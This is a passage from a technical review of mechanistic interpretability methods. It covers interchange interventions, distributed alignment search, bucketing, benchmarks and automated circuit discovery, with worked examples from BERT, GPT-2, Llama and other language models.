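If a hypothesis is correct, scrubbing leaves performance intact, while an interchange intervention often has to change the output in a particular way. Geiger and colleagues point out that scrubbing uses the high-level model only to choose inputs and never intervenes on it. A good result is evidence that the chosen connections are enough to produce the behaviour, but scrubbing doesn't test what the network would do if a variable took a different value. Scrubbing does have the advantage of exposing hypotheses that credit irrelevant neurons. If the credited neuron feeds into nothing, scrubbing scrambles the units that produce the behaviour, and performance collapses.

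### The 2021 experiment on sentence pairs

In the 2021 experiment on BERT, Geiger and colleagues had to decide how to treat hypotheses that hold for only some inputs. Their dataset consists of English sentence pairs generated from templates. The task is to label whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. A known algorithm gives the right label by working out how each phrase relates to its counterpart ("stale bread" entails "bread", for instance) and combining these relations step by step.

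They turned this algorithm into 13 simpler hypotheses, each with one intermediate variable, the relation between one pair of matching words or phrases. For each hypothesis, they tried dozens of locations in BERT's 12 layers. They sampled 1,000 examples that the network labelled correctly and ran swaps on all one million ordered pairs. They then drew a graph with the examples as points and joined two points if the swap succeeded in both directions. On any clique, a set of points that are all joined to one another, the high-level model is an exact summary of the network.

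The hypothesis about the object noun phrase, such as "stale bread", had the best result: at one location in BERT's fourth layer, its largest clique contained 383 of the 1,000 examples. The largest cliques for the other hypotheses contained between 55 and 214. In the comparison network, an LSTM (an older design that reads text one word at a time), no clique contained more than 25. Probes, by contrast, detected information about the object noun phrase at nearly every location in BERT that the researchers considered.

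Geiger and colleagues counted a clique only if it contained at least one pair for which the swap should change the answer, which rules out locations that have no effect. This check is weak because a clique of 383 examples contains 73,153 pairs, and only one of them has to meet the condition. They also tested 22 variants of the best hypothesis, which added a word to the phrase or removed one or two. All had smaller cliques, as expected if the original is right, but the variant that added the noun from the first sentence's subject still had a clique of 372 examples. A difference of 11 examples is little evidence of which words the network combines at that location.

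*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) proposed using interchange interventions to train BERT on the relations that it represented only in part. The hypothesis was that BERT would then solve the task perfectly.

### Finding the inputs where a hypothesis holds

Cliques are a strict standard because one failed swap keeps two examples out of the same clique. An average over swaps is too lenient. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask whether a hypothesis is mostly right or completely misleading if 70% of swaps succeed. They propose using different algorithms to describe the network on different inputs.

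Researchers trained GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, to add three numbers from 1 to 10. For each layer, they tested whether it carried one of the numbers, the sum of two of them, or the total, using DAS to find the relevant directions. Up to layer 4, each number was still available separately. By layer 11, only the total was left. Between those layers, no informative hypothesis fitted well, though the sum of the first two numbers did better than the other two-number sums, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right. The hypothesis that a layer carries the total scored 100% at every layer, but it is nearly uninformative because it is compatible with any order of addition.

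Pîslar and colleagues measure a hypothesis by its faithfulness, which is its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), and its strength, which is the share of inputs it assigns to a non-empty algorithm. A greedy procedure gives each algorithm the largest set of inputs on which its IIA stays above a chosen threshold. In layer 7 of the addition network, combinations of algorithms covered more inputs than single algorithms at thresholds of 90% and above.

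The figures are more exact for a second task, in which GPT-2 evaluates logical expressions. Each expression joins two truth values, X and Y, with "and" or "or", with an optional "not" before X, before Y and before the whole, which makes 64 possible inputs. At a threshold of 100%, hypotheses about X and its "not" each covered at most half of the inputs, while a combination of two covered 75%.

The 75% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a network that ignored both of the locations tested would also reach it. X is true in 32 of the 64 inputs, and swapping X among those should never change the answer, so a swap with no effect gets a perfect score on them. Of the remaining 32, half agree on the value of X after its optional "not", so a second swap with no effect gets a perfect score on 16 more. Another combination covered 88%, which is better evidence because it is more than two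 ignored variables could produce. At a threshold of 80%, every hypothesis covered all the inputs, but a swap of X with no effect already scores about 75% on them.

The procedure also produces lists of inputs without a rule for who belongs on which list. A list of exceptions makes an explanation longer, and it gives no guidance about new inputs. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, look for the rule as well. Their method has four steps:

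1. Choose a task, and keep only the inputs that the network gets right.
2. Find a candidate location for a high-level variable, with DAS or by copying whole activation vectors.
3. Join every two inputs that pass the swap in both directions, and search for a large "bucket" of inputs in which at least 98% of pairs are joined.
4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to, and examine what it relies on.

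They first applied it to a GPT-2 model trained to evaluate "(P and Q) or R", where P, Q and R are each true half the time. They started with a deliberately crude hypothesis whose only variable was the final answer. Using DAS, they found an early location where this hypothesis had an IIA of about 78%. The main bucket contained inputs on which "P and Q" is false, so the answer is R. This suggests that the location carries R rather than the answer. A location that carried only R would have an IIA of 81%, close to the observed 78%. Repeating the procedure on "P and Q" separated P from Q. Li and colleagues conclude that the network computes "(P and Q) or R" as written, rather than the equivalent "(P or R) and (Q or R)".

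The second test used Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small language model from Google. Each prompt listed ten short statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the position of the right statement in the list and then looks up what is there. Only 24% of pairs passed in both directions. Most questions in the main bucket were about the first three statements or the last one, and the hypothesis failed for questions about the middle statements. Earlier researchers had found this pattern by inspecting each position, while the bucketing method recovered it from the graph.

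A simple rule based on those four positions picked out new inputs with an IIA of 90%, and a classifier that used the model's internal features reached 98%. These high scores are informative here because ineffective swaps would score only about 25% if the four positions are equally common, since three quarters of the swaps would then call for a different answer.

The third test used Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. Li and colleagues looked for a subspace that holds the language spoken in a city, separate from its country, continent and time zone. The subspace they found had an IIA of 14.3% on new examples. Bucketing produced one group of mostly English-speaking cities and one of mostly Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. But copying "English" from one English-speaking city to another should change nothing, so a subspace with no effect would score almost as high.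 The high scores within each group are therefore no evidence that the subspace carries language, even for those cities, and the failure between languages counts against the hypothesis.

Requiring a bucket to contain many swaps that should change the answer would fix this and also strengthen the 2021 check. Other limits are harder to remove. The method needs a person to supply the task and a first hypothesis, and Li and colleagues tested it mostly on hypotheses with a single variable. They expect small errors to accumulate when several variables interact, which may leave no large bucket to find.

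## Searching for variables spread over many neurons

Pîslar's team and Li's team both used an automatic search, distributed alignment search (DAS), to choose which part of a layer to swap. DAS can handle a high-level variable that is spread over neurons it shares with other variables, as in the rotated "and" network. It also helps when some set of whole neurons would do, because there are too many sets to try. Geiger and colleagues count about 600 million ways to pick 16 neurons out of 32. Testing them all at their speed of roughly one per second would take 19 years, whereas DAS took eight minutes.

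### How the search works

1. Choose a layer, a token position if the network is a language model, and the number of dimensions, k, that each high-level variable gets.
2. Run the network on a base and a source, and multiply both activation vectors by a rotation matrix R, which starts out random.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base vector with those of the rotated source vector. A second variable would get the next k coordinates, usually from a second source.
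4. Rotate the result back and let the later layers run on it.
5. Make the matching swap in the high-level model and compare the two answers.
6. Adjust R slightly by gradient descent, so that the network's answer moves towards the high-level model's, and repeat with new inputs.

The quantity that gradient descent reduces, the loss, is

Loss(R) = Σ CE[ L(b, with X's rotated coordinates from s), H(b, with X from s) ]

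where the sum runs over base–source pairs (b, s) and CE is cross-entropy. If the high-level model gives one definite answer, cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to that answer. It comes to 0.11 at a probability of 90% and 2.30 at 10%.

IIA would not work as a loss, because it counts successes and a slight turn of R usually leaves the count unchanged. In the earlier swap on the "and" network, with base (0, 1) and source (1, 0), the total reaching the output unit is 1 + cos 2φ when R is off by an angle φ. That is 1.77 at 20 degrees, 1.94 at 10 degrees and 2 when R is exactly right. Only a total of 2 flips the answer, so IIA is the same at 10 degrees as at 20, but the total rises steadily as the angle shrinks, which gives the search a slope to follow.

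The search changes only R, while the network's weights and the high-level model stay fixed. The 2021 proposal to train BERT with interchange interventions used the same kind of loss but changed the network itself. Coordinates not assigned to any variable keep their base values. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes them as a leftover subspace for activity that makes no difference to the behaviour. The claim that this activity makes no difference is part of the hypothesis being tested.

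For a single variable only the k chosen directions matter, so we can learn just those. The swap then becomes

h_new = h_base + R Rᵀ (h_source − h_base)

where R has k perpendicular columns of length one. Multiplying by R Rᵀ keeps the part of the difference between the two vectors that lies along these directions and discards the rest.

### Equality, entailment and what 100% leaves open

Geiger and colleagues first ran DAS in 2023, on their trained network for hierarchical equality. With 16 neurons per layer and eight dimensions per variable, the scores were:

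| Variables in the high-level model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equality verdicts | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| First pair's verdict only | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| Identity of the first object | 52% | 53% | 51% |

Chance is 50%. The verdicts are present in layer 1 but almost absent by layer 2, presumably because the network has already combined them into its answer. No layer supports the algorithm that carries only the first object forward. A search over blocks of unrotated neurons in layer 1 reached at most 60% for the two verdicts, and the unrotated alignment closest to the learned one reached 73%. The DAS scores are the best of three runs and were measured on the pairs used to train the rotation, so they somewhat overstate how well the method works.

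The researchers then tested whether the directions for "the first pair is equal" encode the result of the comparison or just the two objects, which the network would compare later. They froze the first rotation and trained a second one inside the subspace it had found, to look for the identity of the first object. The second rotation scored only 51%, so the subspace seems to encode the result of the comparison.

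The same check gave a different result for BERT. The task used sentence pairs that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", and BERT had to classify whether the first sentence entails the second. A negation in the sentences reverses the answer. In layer 9, DAS found 256 dimensions for "the first word entails the second" and another 256 for "there is a negation", with an IIA of 100%. But a second rotation could split the entailment dimensions into parts that identified the separate words, with an IIA of 98%. Layer 9 therefore still represented the individual words, and the network computed their relation afterwards.

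Both scores are perfect, and the high-level model is a correct summary in both cases. In BERT, any two word pairs that stand in the same relation have the same effect on the answer, so treating them as one value is a legitimate value merge. But IIA can't show whether the network has already done the merging. Concluding from a score of 100% that layer 9 represents entailment gets the timing wrong.

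Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks, which answer at chance. The search failed in small networks, but IIA rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input, because a large enough random network contains some directions that happen to change the answer in the right way. They conclude that DAS cannot build new behaviour out of random structure, but their result supports this only for networks of modest width.

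### Learning the number of dimensions

DAS still needs someone to choose k. For a layer of 1,024 neurons that means up to 1,024 separate searches, or a guess. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, replaced the guess with a learned boundary in a version called Boundless DAS. Each rotated coordinate, numbered i, gets a weight between 0 and 1:

M_i = sigmoid((i − b₁)/β) × sigmoid((b₂ − i)/β)

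The weight M_i is near 1 between the boundaries b₁ and b₂ and near 0 outside them. A swap sets the coordinate to (1 − M_i) times its base value plus M_i times its source value. At first β is large and the edges are soft, so gradient descent can move the boundaries. As β shrinks towards zero, each coordinate becomes either fully swapped or left unchanged.

Wu and colleagues tried this on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model tuned to follow instructions. The prompt told it to say yes only if an item cost between, say, 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then gave a price. Alpaca answered 85% of these questions correctly. Four algorithms would answer all of them:

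| Intermediate variables | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the price above the lower limit? | 90% | about 50% |
| Is it above the lower limit? Is it below the upper one? | 86% | about 50% |
| The mid-point of the price range | 70% | about 60% |
| The price range itself | 72% | about 60% |

For example, a price of 9.50 is above the lower limit of 1.30 but also above the upper limit of 8.55, so the answer is no. If we copy in "below the upper limit" from a run with a price of 3.50, the answer should become yes. The first two algorithms are compatible, since the one-variable version leaves the second check to the final step. The other two gain only 10 to 12 points over a random rotation, so the evidence for them is weak. The limit checks appeared around layer 10, shortly after the price, and later at the last token. Each took up 5–10% of the 4,096 dimensions, or a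 few hundred dimensions for a single true-or-false value.

The transfer tests are more convincing than the headline scores. A rotation learned with the range 5.49–8.49 had an IIA of 95% on the range 2.51–5.51. IIA was 83% when unrelated text came before the instruction, and also when the prompt asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". On an untrained network with the same architecture, the search reached an IIA of up to 69%, hardly better than the 66% from always giving the most common answer, and this fell to zero under the same changes of prompt. The search also found directions in the untrained network that pushed it towards the words "dog" and "give".

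These 2023 experiments are now dated. One used a toy network, one used BERT, and the largest used a model that was soon superseded. Researchers still use the method, and the obvious next step was to compare it with the alternatives.

### A common test for finding variables

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. One half scores methods for finding circuits. The other half fixes a high-level model and a set of input pairs for each task, and measures how well a method can locate a given variable. The score is IIA on inputs that the network answers correctly, except in one task, where it is the error in predicted output strengths. The language models are Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and GPT-2 small, though not every task uses every model.

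In the multiple-choice tasks, the hypothesis is that the model first finds the position of the right option and then looks up the letter there. The source uses different letters from the base so that these two variables can be separated. Suppose the base has options A to D with the fourth one right, and the source has options P to S with the second one right. Swapping the position should give B, the base's second letter, while swapping the answer letter should give Q. Other tasks cover two-digit addition, facts about cities (their country, continent and language), and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which should end with "Mary".

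Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with four alternatives. The crudest swaps the whole activation vector. The other three learn a mask that selects useful units from a ready-made set. The units are neurons in one method, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) in another, and the features of a sparse autoencoder in the third. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns, without labels, to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Many researchers had hoped that these features would be the natural units of a network.

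The table gives IIA in Llama, in per cent, as an average over layers with the best layer in brackets.

| Method | Answer letter | Answer position | Continent | Country | Carried 1 in addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 (100) | 77 (91) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 54 (65) |
| Mask over neurons | 86 (100) | 66 (73) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 47 (58) |
| Mask over principal components | 65 (99) | 53 (74) | 62 (74) | 48 (54) | 37 (56) |
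| Mask over autoencoder features | 80 (99) | 58 (65) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 38 (55) |
| Whole vector | 77 (100) | 46 (68) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 35 (45) |

DAS does best in every column, as expected, since it is the only method that builds its directions to fit the high-level model. Mueller and colleagues treat it as a ceiling for the other methods. The comparison among the three masks is fairer because they all select from units fixed in advance. Among these, autoencoder features do no better than plain neurons and usually do worse. This is evidence against using them to find variables we can already name, but weaker evidence about their use for finding variables nobody has thought of.

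A perfect score in the best layer means little when the variable is the answer letter, because the last token's vector already holds the answer late in the network, and copying the whole vector copies the answer too. Position is harder to find because the correct output after copying differs from the output of both original runs.

Country is harder still to isolate. Half the questions are about the attribute that the swap targets and half are about another, so a swap that changes every attribute or none scores about 50%. DAS averages 58%, not far above that. The test is demanding. After we replace France with Japan in a prompt about Paris, the model should name Japan as the country but still place the city in Europe, and training doesn't require a network to store those two facts separately. No method isolated the carried 1. In Gemma the results were at chance, and Mueller and colleagues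 suggest that there may be no such variable.

In a public competition later in 2025, one team worked on this half of the benchmark. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that the team's two non-linear variants of DAS raised the average for country from 58% to 70% in Llama. The variant it tried on the carried 1 brought no gain. Arad and colleagues add that such flexible maps may locate variables that the network does not have.

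### How Llama works out the month

*Arithmetic in the Wild*, from 2026, used DAS to decide between two accounts of how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions like "what month is six months after August?" Earlier researchers had found that language models arrange the months in a circle within their activations, so the model might move six steps round that circle. Or it might turn August into 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 into February.

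The researchers trained DAS separately on months, weekdays, hours of the day and plain sums, at the last token of the question. In every layer, they searched after the attention heads and again after the MLP, a block of ordinary neurons that follows them. The best subspaces had eight dimensions for months and weekdays and 16 for hours and sums, far fewer than the few hundred for Alpaca. Swapping the starting month worked almost every time just before the MLP of layer 18. Its IIA fell by about 80 points just after that MLP, where swapping the resulting month began to work every time. Layer 18 stood out in all four tasks.

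These swaps locate the step but can't show what it computes. Within the months task, the predictions are exactly the same whether the directions hold "14" or "February". As with BERT, a perfect score doesn't show how finely the network distinguishes the values. Swaps between tasks helped resolve this. Copying the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months should produce "February", and it did so about as often as the model answers such questions correctly by itself. In the other direction, copying from "six months after August" into a sum made the model output 14 or, oddly, 114. Across all the months questions, this kind of swap gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases and never produced a month. Sums of 9 and 21 gave different numbers even though both mean September.

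So *Arithmetic in the Wild* concludes that Llama adds first and converts later. Probing supports this, since probes find no circle of months at the last token in layer 18, and the circle for the answer only becomes reliable from about layer 22. The finding also explains some mistakes, in which the model adds correctly but fails to convert the total to a month. For example, the model tends to give the wrong answer when asked for the month twenty months after October, where the right total is 30. Among questions it got wrong, 63% of swaps into a sum revealed the right total.

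The study also found that 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2% of the total, write strongly into the directions that DAS found for sums. Setting these neurons to zero cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. Zeroing all the other neurons in that MLP instead left accuracy at 86%. Nearly all the neurons that matter for months, weekdays and hours are among these 28.

Each neuron responds to the sum in a repeating pattern, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, so together the neurons encode the sum's remainder when divided by each of these numbers. For 18 + 4, the period-2 neurons indicate an even number, and the period-5 and period-20 neurons both indicate a remainder of 2. The longer periods give the sum's rough size and the shorter ones narrow it down. Zeroing the two period-2 neurons shifted the model towards neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. This method doesn't require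 carrying a 1, which may be why the benchmark found so little sign of a carried 1 in the same model.

The high-level model here is small, and it has been well tested, but only on one network and only for counting forwards. Nobody yet knows how the later layers turn 14 into February.

### Starting without a hypothesis

In every study so far, a person proposed an algorithm and then searched the network for it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where". A failed search is ambiguous because, as Wu and colleagues point out, the variable may be stored in a form that the search can't reach, or nobody may have thought of the right algorithm. For a network that predicts how proteins fold, there may be no human algorithm to propose.

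Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, try to learn the high-level model from the low-level variables alone. They assume that the low-level variables influence one another through a small number of hidden factors. If four neurons each affect five later neurons, there are 20 links to explain. If all that influence passes through one factor, nine links are enough: four going in and five coming out. In matrix form,

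A = Q ⋄ Rᵀ

where A records which low-level variable affects which, Q records which variables feed each factor, and R (no longer a rotation) records which variables each factor feeds. The product ⋄ puts a link from one variable to another exactly when some factor connects them. The assumption is that A has low rank, meaning that far fewer factors than variables will do.

Saulus and colleagues prove that if a system has this structure, the model made of the factors alone is an exact transformation of it for every probability distribution over its background conditions. This is the stricter version of the commuting condition that Beckers and Halpern asked for. The result requires a looser definition of a high-level intervention, which may now change how a total depends on the votes instead of fixing the total's value. Setting a single vote in the election example would then have a high-level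 counterpart.

A second theorem gives conditions under which the factors are unique. Each factor needs at least one variable that feeds it and no other factor, and at least one variable that it alone feeds. Saulus and colleagues call these variables anchors. Given anchors, there is only one way to split A into Q and R, apart from the order of the factors. Recovering A from data requires further assumptions, including that there are no hidden common causes and that a real causal link always leaves a visible dependence (the no-cancellation assumption). Even then, the factors' values are partly arbitrary, because a relabelled version of a factor would fit the data equally well. This ambiguity is smaller if, for example, the factor is a linear function of the variables that feed it, in which case only its scale and zero point are undetermined.

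If every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, the wiring satisfies the low-rank assumption trivially, because each pair of neighbouring layers can have a single factor whose value is the state of the entire layer. The assumption is informative only if each factor is something small, such as a single number. Whether trained networks come close to that is an empirical question.

The learning method searches for factors that best predict the low-level variables, with penalties that rule out causal loops, require anchors and keep the links sparse. In tests on artificial systems with known factors, the average correlation between the learned and true factors was 0.83 when at least one of the two steps (into or out of the factors) was linear, and 0.63 when both were non-linear. The theory predicts this drop, because the learned factors can be non-linearly distorted versions of the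 true ones when neither step is linear.

To test the method on real networks, Saulus and colleagues trained five small ones to decide whether a number below a million is divisible by 6. People do this by checking divisibility by 2 and by 3, so those are the natural intermediate variables, along with the sum of the digits. The method had to summarise each network's 96 hidden activations with three factors. Saulus and colleagues then compared the factors with these candidate concepts, using divisibility by 5, 7 and 11 as irrelevant controls. People still have to supply a hypothesis, but they do so at the end of the process instead of the start, when they choose the concepts used to name the factors. A match between a factor and "divisible by 3" would only be the kind of evidence a probe provides.

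## Reducing a network to a sufficient circuit

We can also look for a small explanation among the network's own components. We pick a behaviour, keep a subset of the components, ablate the rest and check whether the behaviour remains. If it does, the subset is a sufficient circuit. This requires a set of inputs and a way to score the output, but no theory of how the network does the task. Searching for high-level variables, by contrast, requires someone to propose an algorithm, or at least a list of concepts to compare with the results.

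### Three criteria for a circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts these scores into probabilities. The researchers subtracted the logit of the repeated name from the logit of the right name. The difference averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the repeated one. The right name scored higher in 99.3% of sentences.

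"Interpretability in the Wild" ablates a component by replacing its activation with its average over sentences built from the same template as the input but with three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name appears twice and keeps the information that a name should come next.

Let M be the whole network and C the circuit, meaning the network with everything outside C ablated. Let F be the average logit difference, and let "\ K" mean that we also ablate the components in K. The three criteria are:

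- Sufficiency: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: |F(M \ K) − F(C \ K)| is small for every subset K of C.
- Minimality: for every component v in C, there is some K in the rest of C for which |F(C \ K) − F(C \ (K and v))| is large.

Wang and colleagues, like most circuit researchers, call the first criterion faithfulness. "Sufficiency" is the safer name, because the criterion compares outputs, and a circuit could meet it without producing those outputs the way the network does.

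The second criterion, completeness, requires a circuit to include the network's redundant components. Suppose a network contains two identical sub-circuits, A and B, and answers correctly if either one works. A is sufficient by itself but incomplete, because if we remove A, the network still works through B, while the circuit has nothing left. A and B together are complete. They are also minimal, even though removing A alone changes nothing, because each part of A becomes essential once we ablate B. Stricter definitions of minimality would reject this pair.

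F is an average, so errors can cancel. A circuit with a logit difference of 7.12 on half the sentences and 0 on the other half would get a perfect sufficiency score. The LessWrong post *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* warns that all three formulas can give counterintuitive results, even though they sound reasonable when described in words.

### The indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues found a circuit in GPT-2 small that includes 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. They identified these heads by path patching, working backwards from the output.

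| Type of head | Number | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next token |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repeat |
| Induction | 4 | Signal the same repeat, by way of the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Move this signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
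| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Mostly copy the name when the regular name movers are ablated |

Together, the heads carry out a short algorithm: find the names, discard any that appears twice and output the one that is left.

The circuit's logit difference was 87% of the network's, a gap of 0.46. The circuit did well on completeness when the researchers ablated random subsets of heads or whole types of head, but a greedy search found subsets with a gap of up to 3.09, almost as large as the network's entire logit difference. The circuit therefore fails the completeness criterion, which covers every subset. Every head passed the minimality test, but the threshold was only 1% of the original logit difference. Two backup heads changed the logit difference by just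 0.04, and only after the researchers had ablated other name-moving heads and the negative ones.

A simpler circuit without backup or negative heads, and with fewer induction and duplicate token heads, came within 0.1 of the network's score. It has 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit, so it would be the better circuit if sufficiency were the only criterion. Random ablations showed that it was much less complete than the full circuit.

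The count of 26 includes only attention heads. All the MLP layers kept running, and ablating all but the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1, meaning the network preferred the wrong name.

The explanation correctly predicted that if the network detects a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23%, while the share was 0.4% when the extra sentence was about John. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

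### Three ways to search

Automatic methods treat the network as a graph. Each head and MLP layer reads the sum of all earlier outputs, so an edge runs from every component to every later one. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. To remove an edge, we replace the sender's contribution to one receiver with its value on a contrast input, for example the same sentence with a third name in place of the second "John". The sender's contributions to other receivers are unchanged. There are 2^32,491 possible circuits, too many to test, so every method uses a shortcut.

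The greedy method is Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, designed to imitate what researchers did by hand:

1. Start with the whole graph and choose a threshold τ.
2. Work from the output back to the input, removing one edge at a time. After each removal, measure the KL divergence between the network's predictions and the reduced graph's, which is zero if they are identical.
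3. If the removal adds less than τ to the divergence, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise, put it back.

GPT-2 completes prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. For this task, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which were in the circuit that researchers had already found by hand. But the importance of an edge depends on which others ACDC has already removed. In the network with two identical sub-circuits, ACDC would delete whichever one it tested first and keep the other, so the result would be sufficient but incomplete. It also tends to miss components that make the right answer less likely. Conmy and colleagues recovered the negative name movers only with very small thresholds. ACDC also needs a separate run for every edge, which is impractical for large models.

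Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, score each edge by

effect ≈ (e_contrast − e_original) · ∂L/∂e

where e is the activation the edge carries and L is the output measure. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores of all the edges at once, and the highest-scoring edges form the circuit.

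The formula assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation. This fails in the hand-built equality network on the input (1, 0, 1, 0), where both pairs are unequal and y = ReLU(−1.98) = 0. ReLU is flat there, so the estimated effect of every hidden unit is zero, but copying the second-pair units from (1, 0, 1, 1) raises y to 0.01 and flips the answer. In a small trained transformer, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects and were about twice as large on average. Their method still recovered published circuits better than ACDC overall, perhaps because a rough ranking is enough to identify the most important edges.

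Hanna and colleagues reduced the problem of flat slopes by averaging the slope over five points between the contrast input and the original. In the equality network, this average would still be zero, because the slope is non-zero only in the first 0.5% of the path. Across six tasks in GPT-2 small, averaging always did at least as well as plain attribution patching. For subject–verb agreement, the plain method found no useful circuit with fewer than 1,000 edges. But on indirect objects, both methods levelled off at about 60% of the network's performance, while circuits built from real patches passed 80%.

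They also warn against judging a circuit by its overlap with a known one. The circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category ("diamonds" are "gems") had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit achieved 61% of normal performance on capitals, but the capitals circuit achieved only 20% on categories.

The third approach is to learn a mask over the edges. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) introduces Edge Pruning, which gives each edge a weight z between 0 and 1. The edge carries z times its original value plus (1 − z) times its contrast value. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together, so it can take account of interactions between edges. It keeps the circuit's output close to the full network's while pushing most weights towards zero, and a final step rounds each weight to 0 or 1.

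Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three methods' divergence on indirect object identification, using 30 sentence templates and circuits that kept 3.4% of the edges. Lower divergence is better.

| Method | Divergence, 200 examples | Time | Divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | – |
| Attribution patching | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
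| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Picking one of the two names at random would give a KL divergence of 0.69, so at this size the first two methods did worse than guessing. The measure suits Edge Pruning, which trains on it. Plain attribution patching can't use it, because the divergence is at its minimum when nothing is ablated, so its slope there is zero.

Masks also work on larger models. On logical expressions in CodeLlama-13B, Edge Pruning kept 1,041 of 3.9 million edges and lost under three points of accuracy (79%, against 82% for the full model), though the search used 32 high-end GPUs. But the circuit gave the same answer as the full model in only 90% of cases, even though the only possible answers are true and false, so the two made some different mistakes despite their similar accuracy.

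*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that learned masks found much smaller circuits than gradient scores did at every level of performance. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* points out that part of this difference in size may be spurious. A search that can ablate many nodes completely can pick important ones whose effects cancel out, and so reach almost any result with very few nodes left. The commenter suggests ablating nodes at random strengths, which would make this cancellation hard to maintain.

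Mueller and colleagues found that attribution and mask methods did best on the circuit half of their benchmark. They scored each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, so that the result didn't depend on one threshold. One score measures how well the circuit performs the task, and the other measures how closely it matches the full network. Including components that hurt performance, such as the negative name movers, lowers the first score but improves the second.

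A circuit can have a good average score and still be unstable. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that small changes in the data or settings produce very different circuits, and that fast approximations add to the noise. This fits the results of the 2025 competition, where Arad and colleagues found that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions worked particularly well.

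### The ablation helps to define the task

Researchers can set an ablated component to zero, to its mean or to its value on another input (resampling), and this choice can change which components belong in the circuit. The earlier network for the larger of two numbers outputs half of y₁ + y₂ + y₃, where y₃ is the sum of the inputs. Suppose the inputs in our task always add up to 10. On (7, 3), the hidden units hold 4, 0 and 10, and the output is 7. Setting y₃ to zero changes the output to 2, so y₃ belongs in the circuit. But the mean of y₃ and its value on any other input are both 10, so mean ablation and resampling leave the output at 7, and y₃ is left out of the circuit. Zero ablation tests what the network needs to produce the answer at all, while mean ablation and resampling test what it needs to tell the inputs in the task apart.

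Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that Conmy and colleagues had used one kind of ablation to define the correct circuits in a published evaluation and another to search for them. Conmy and colleagues tested search methods on tiny transformers compiled from known programs, including one that computes the share of characters so far that are x's. One connection in this model carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. They counted it as part of the correct circuit because zero ablation requires it. But they searched with resampling, which replaces the connection's value with an identical one from another input and so makes the connection unnecessary. As a result, the search methods seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used resampling and edge ablation throughout, all three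 methods recovered the circuits perfectly.

Mean ablation and resampling can also give different results, because a resampled value pushes the network towards a particular wrong answer. In one task, a model has to say whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. With mean ablation, a network that has lost all relevant information gets about 33% right. With resampling, the published circuit scored 0%, because the resampled values always come from an athlete who plays a different sport. The original researchers only wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, so this score does not refute their work. Ablating the circuit itself destroyed performance with both methods, which is evidence that the circuit is necessary.

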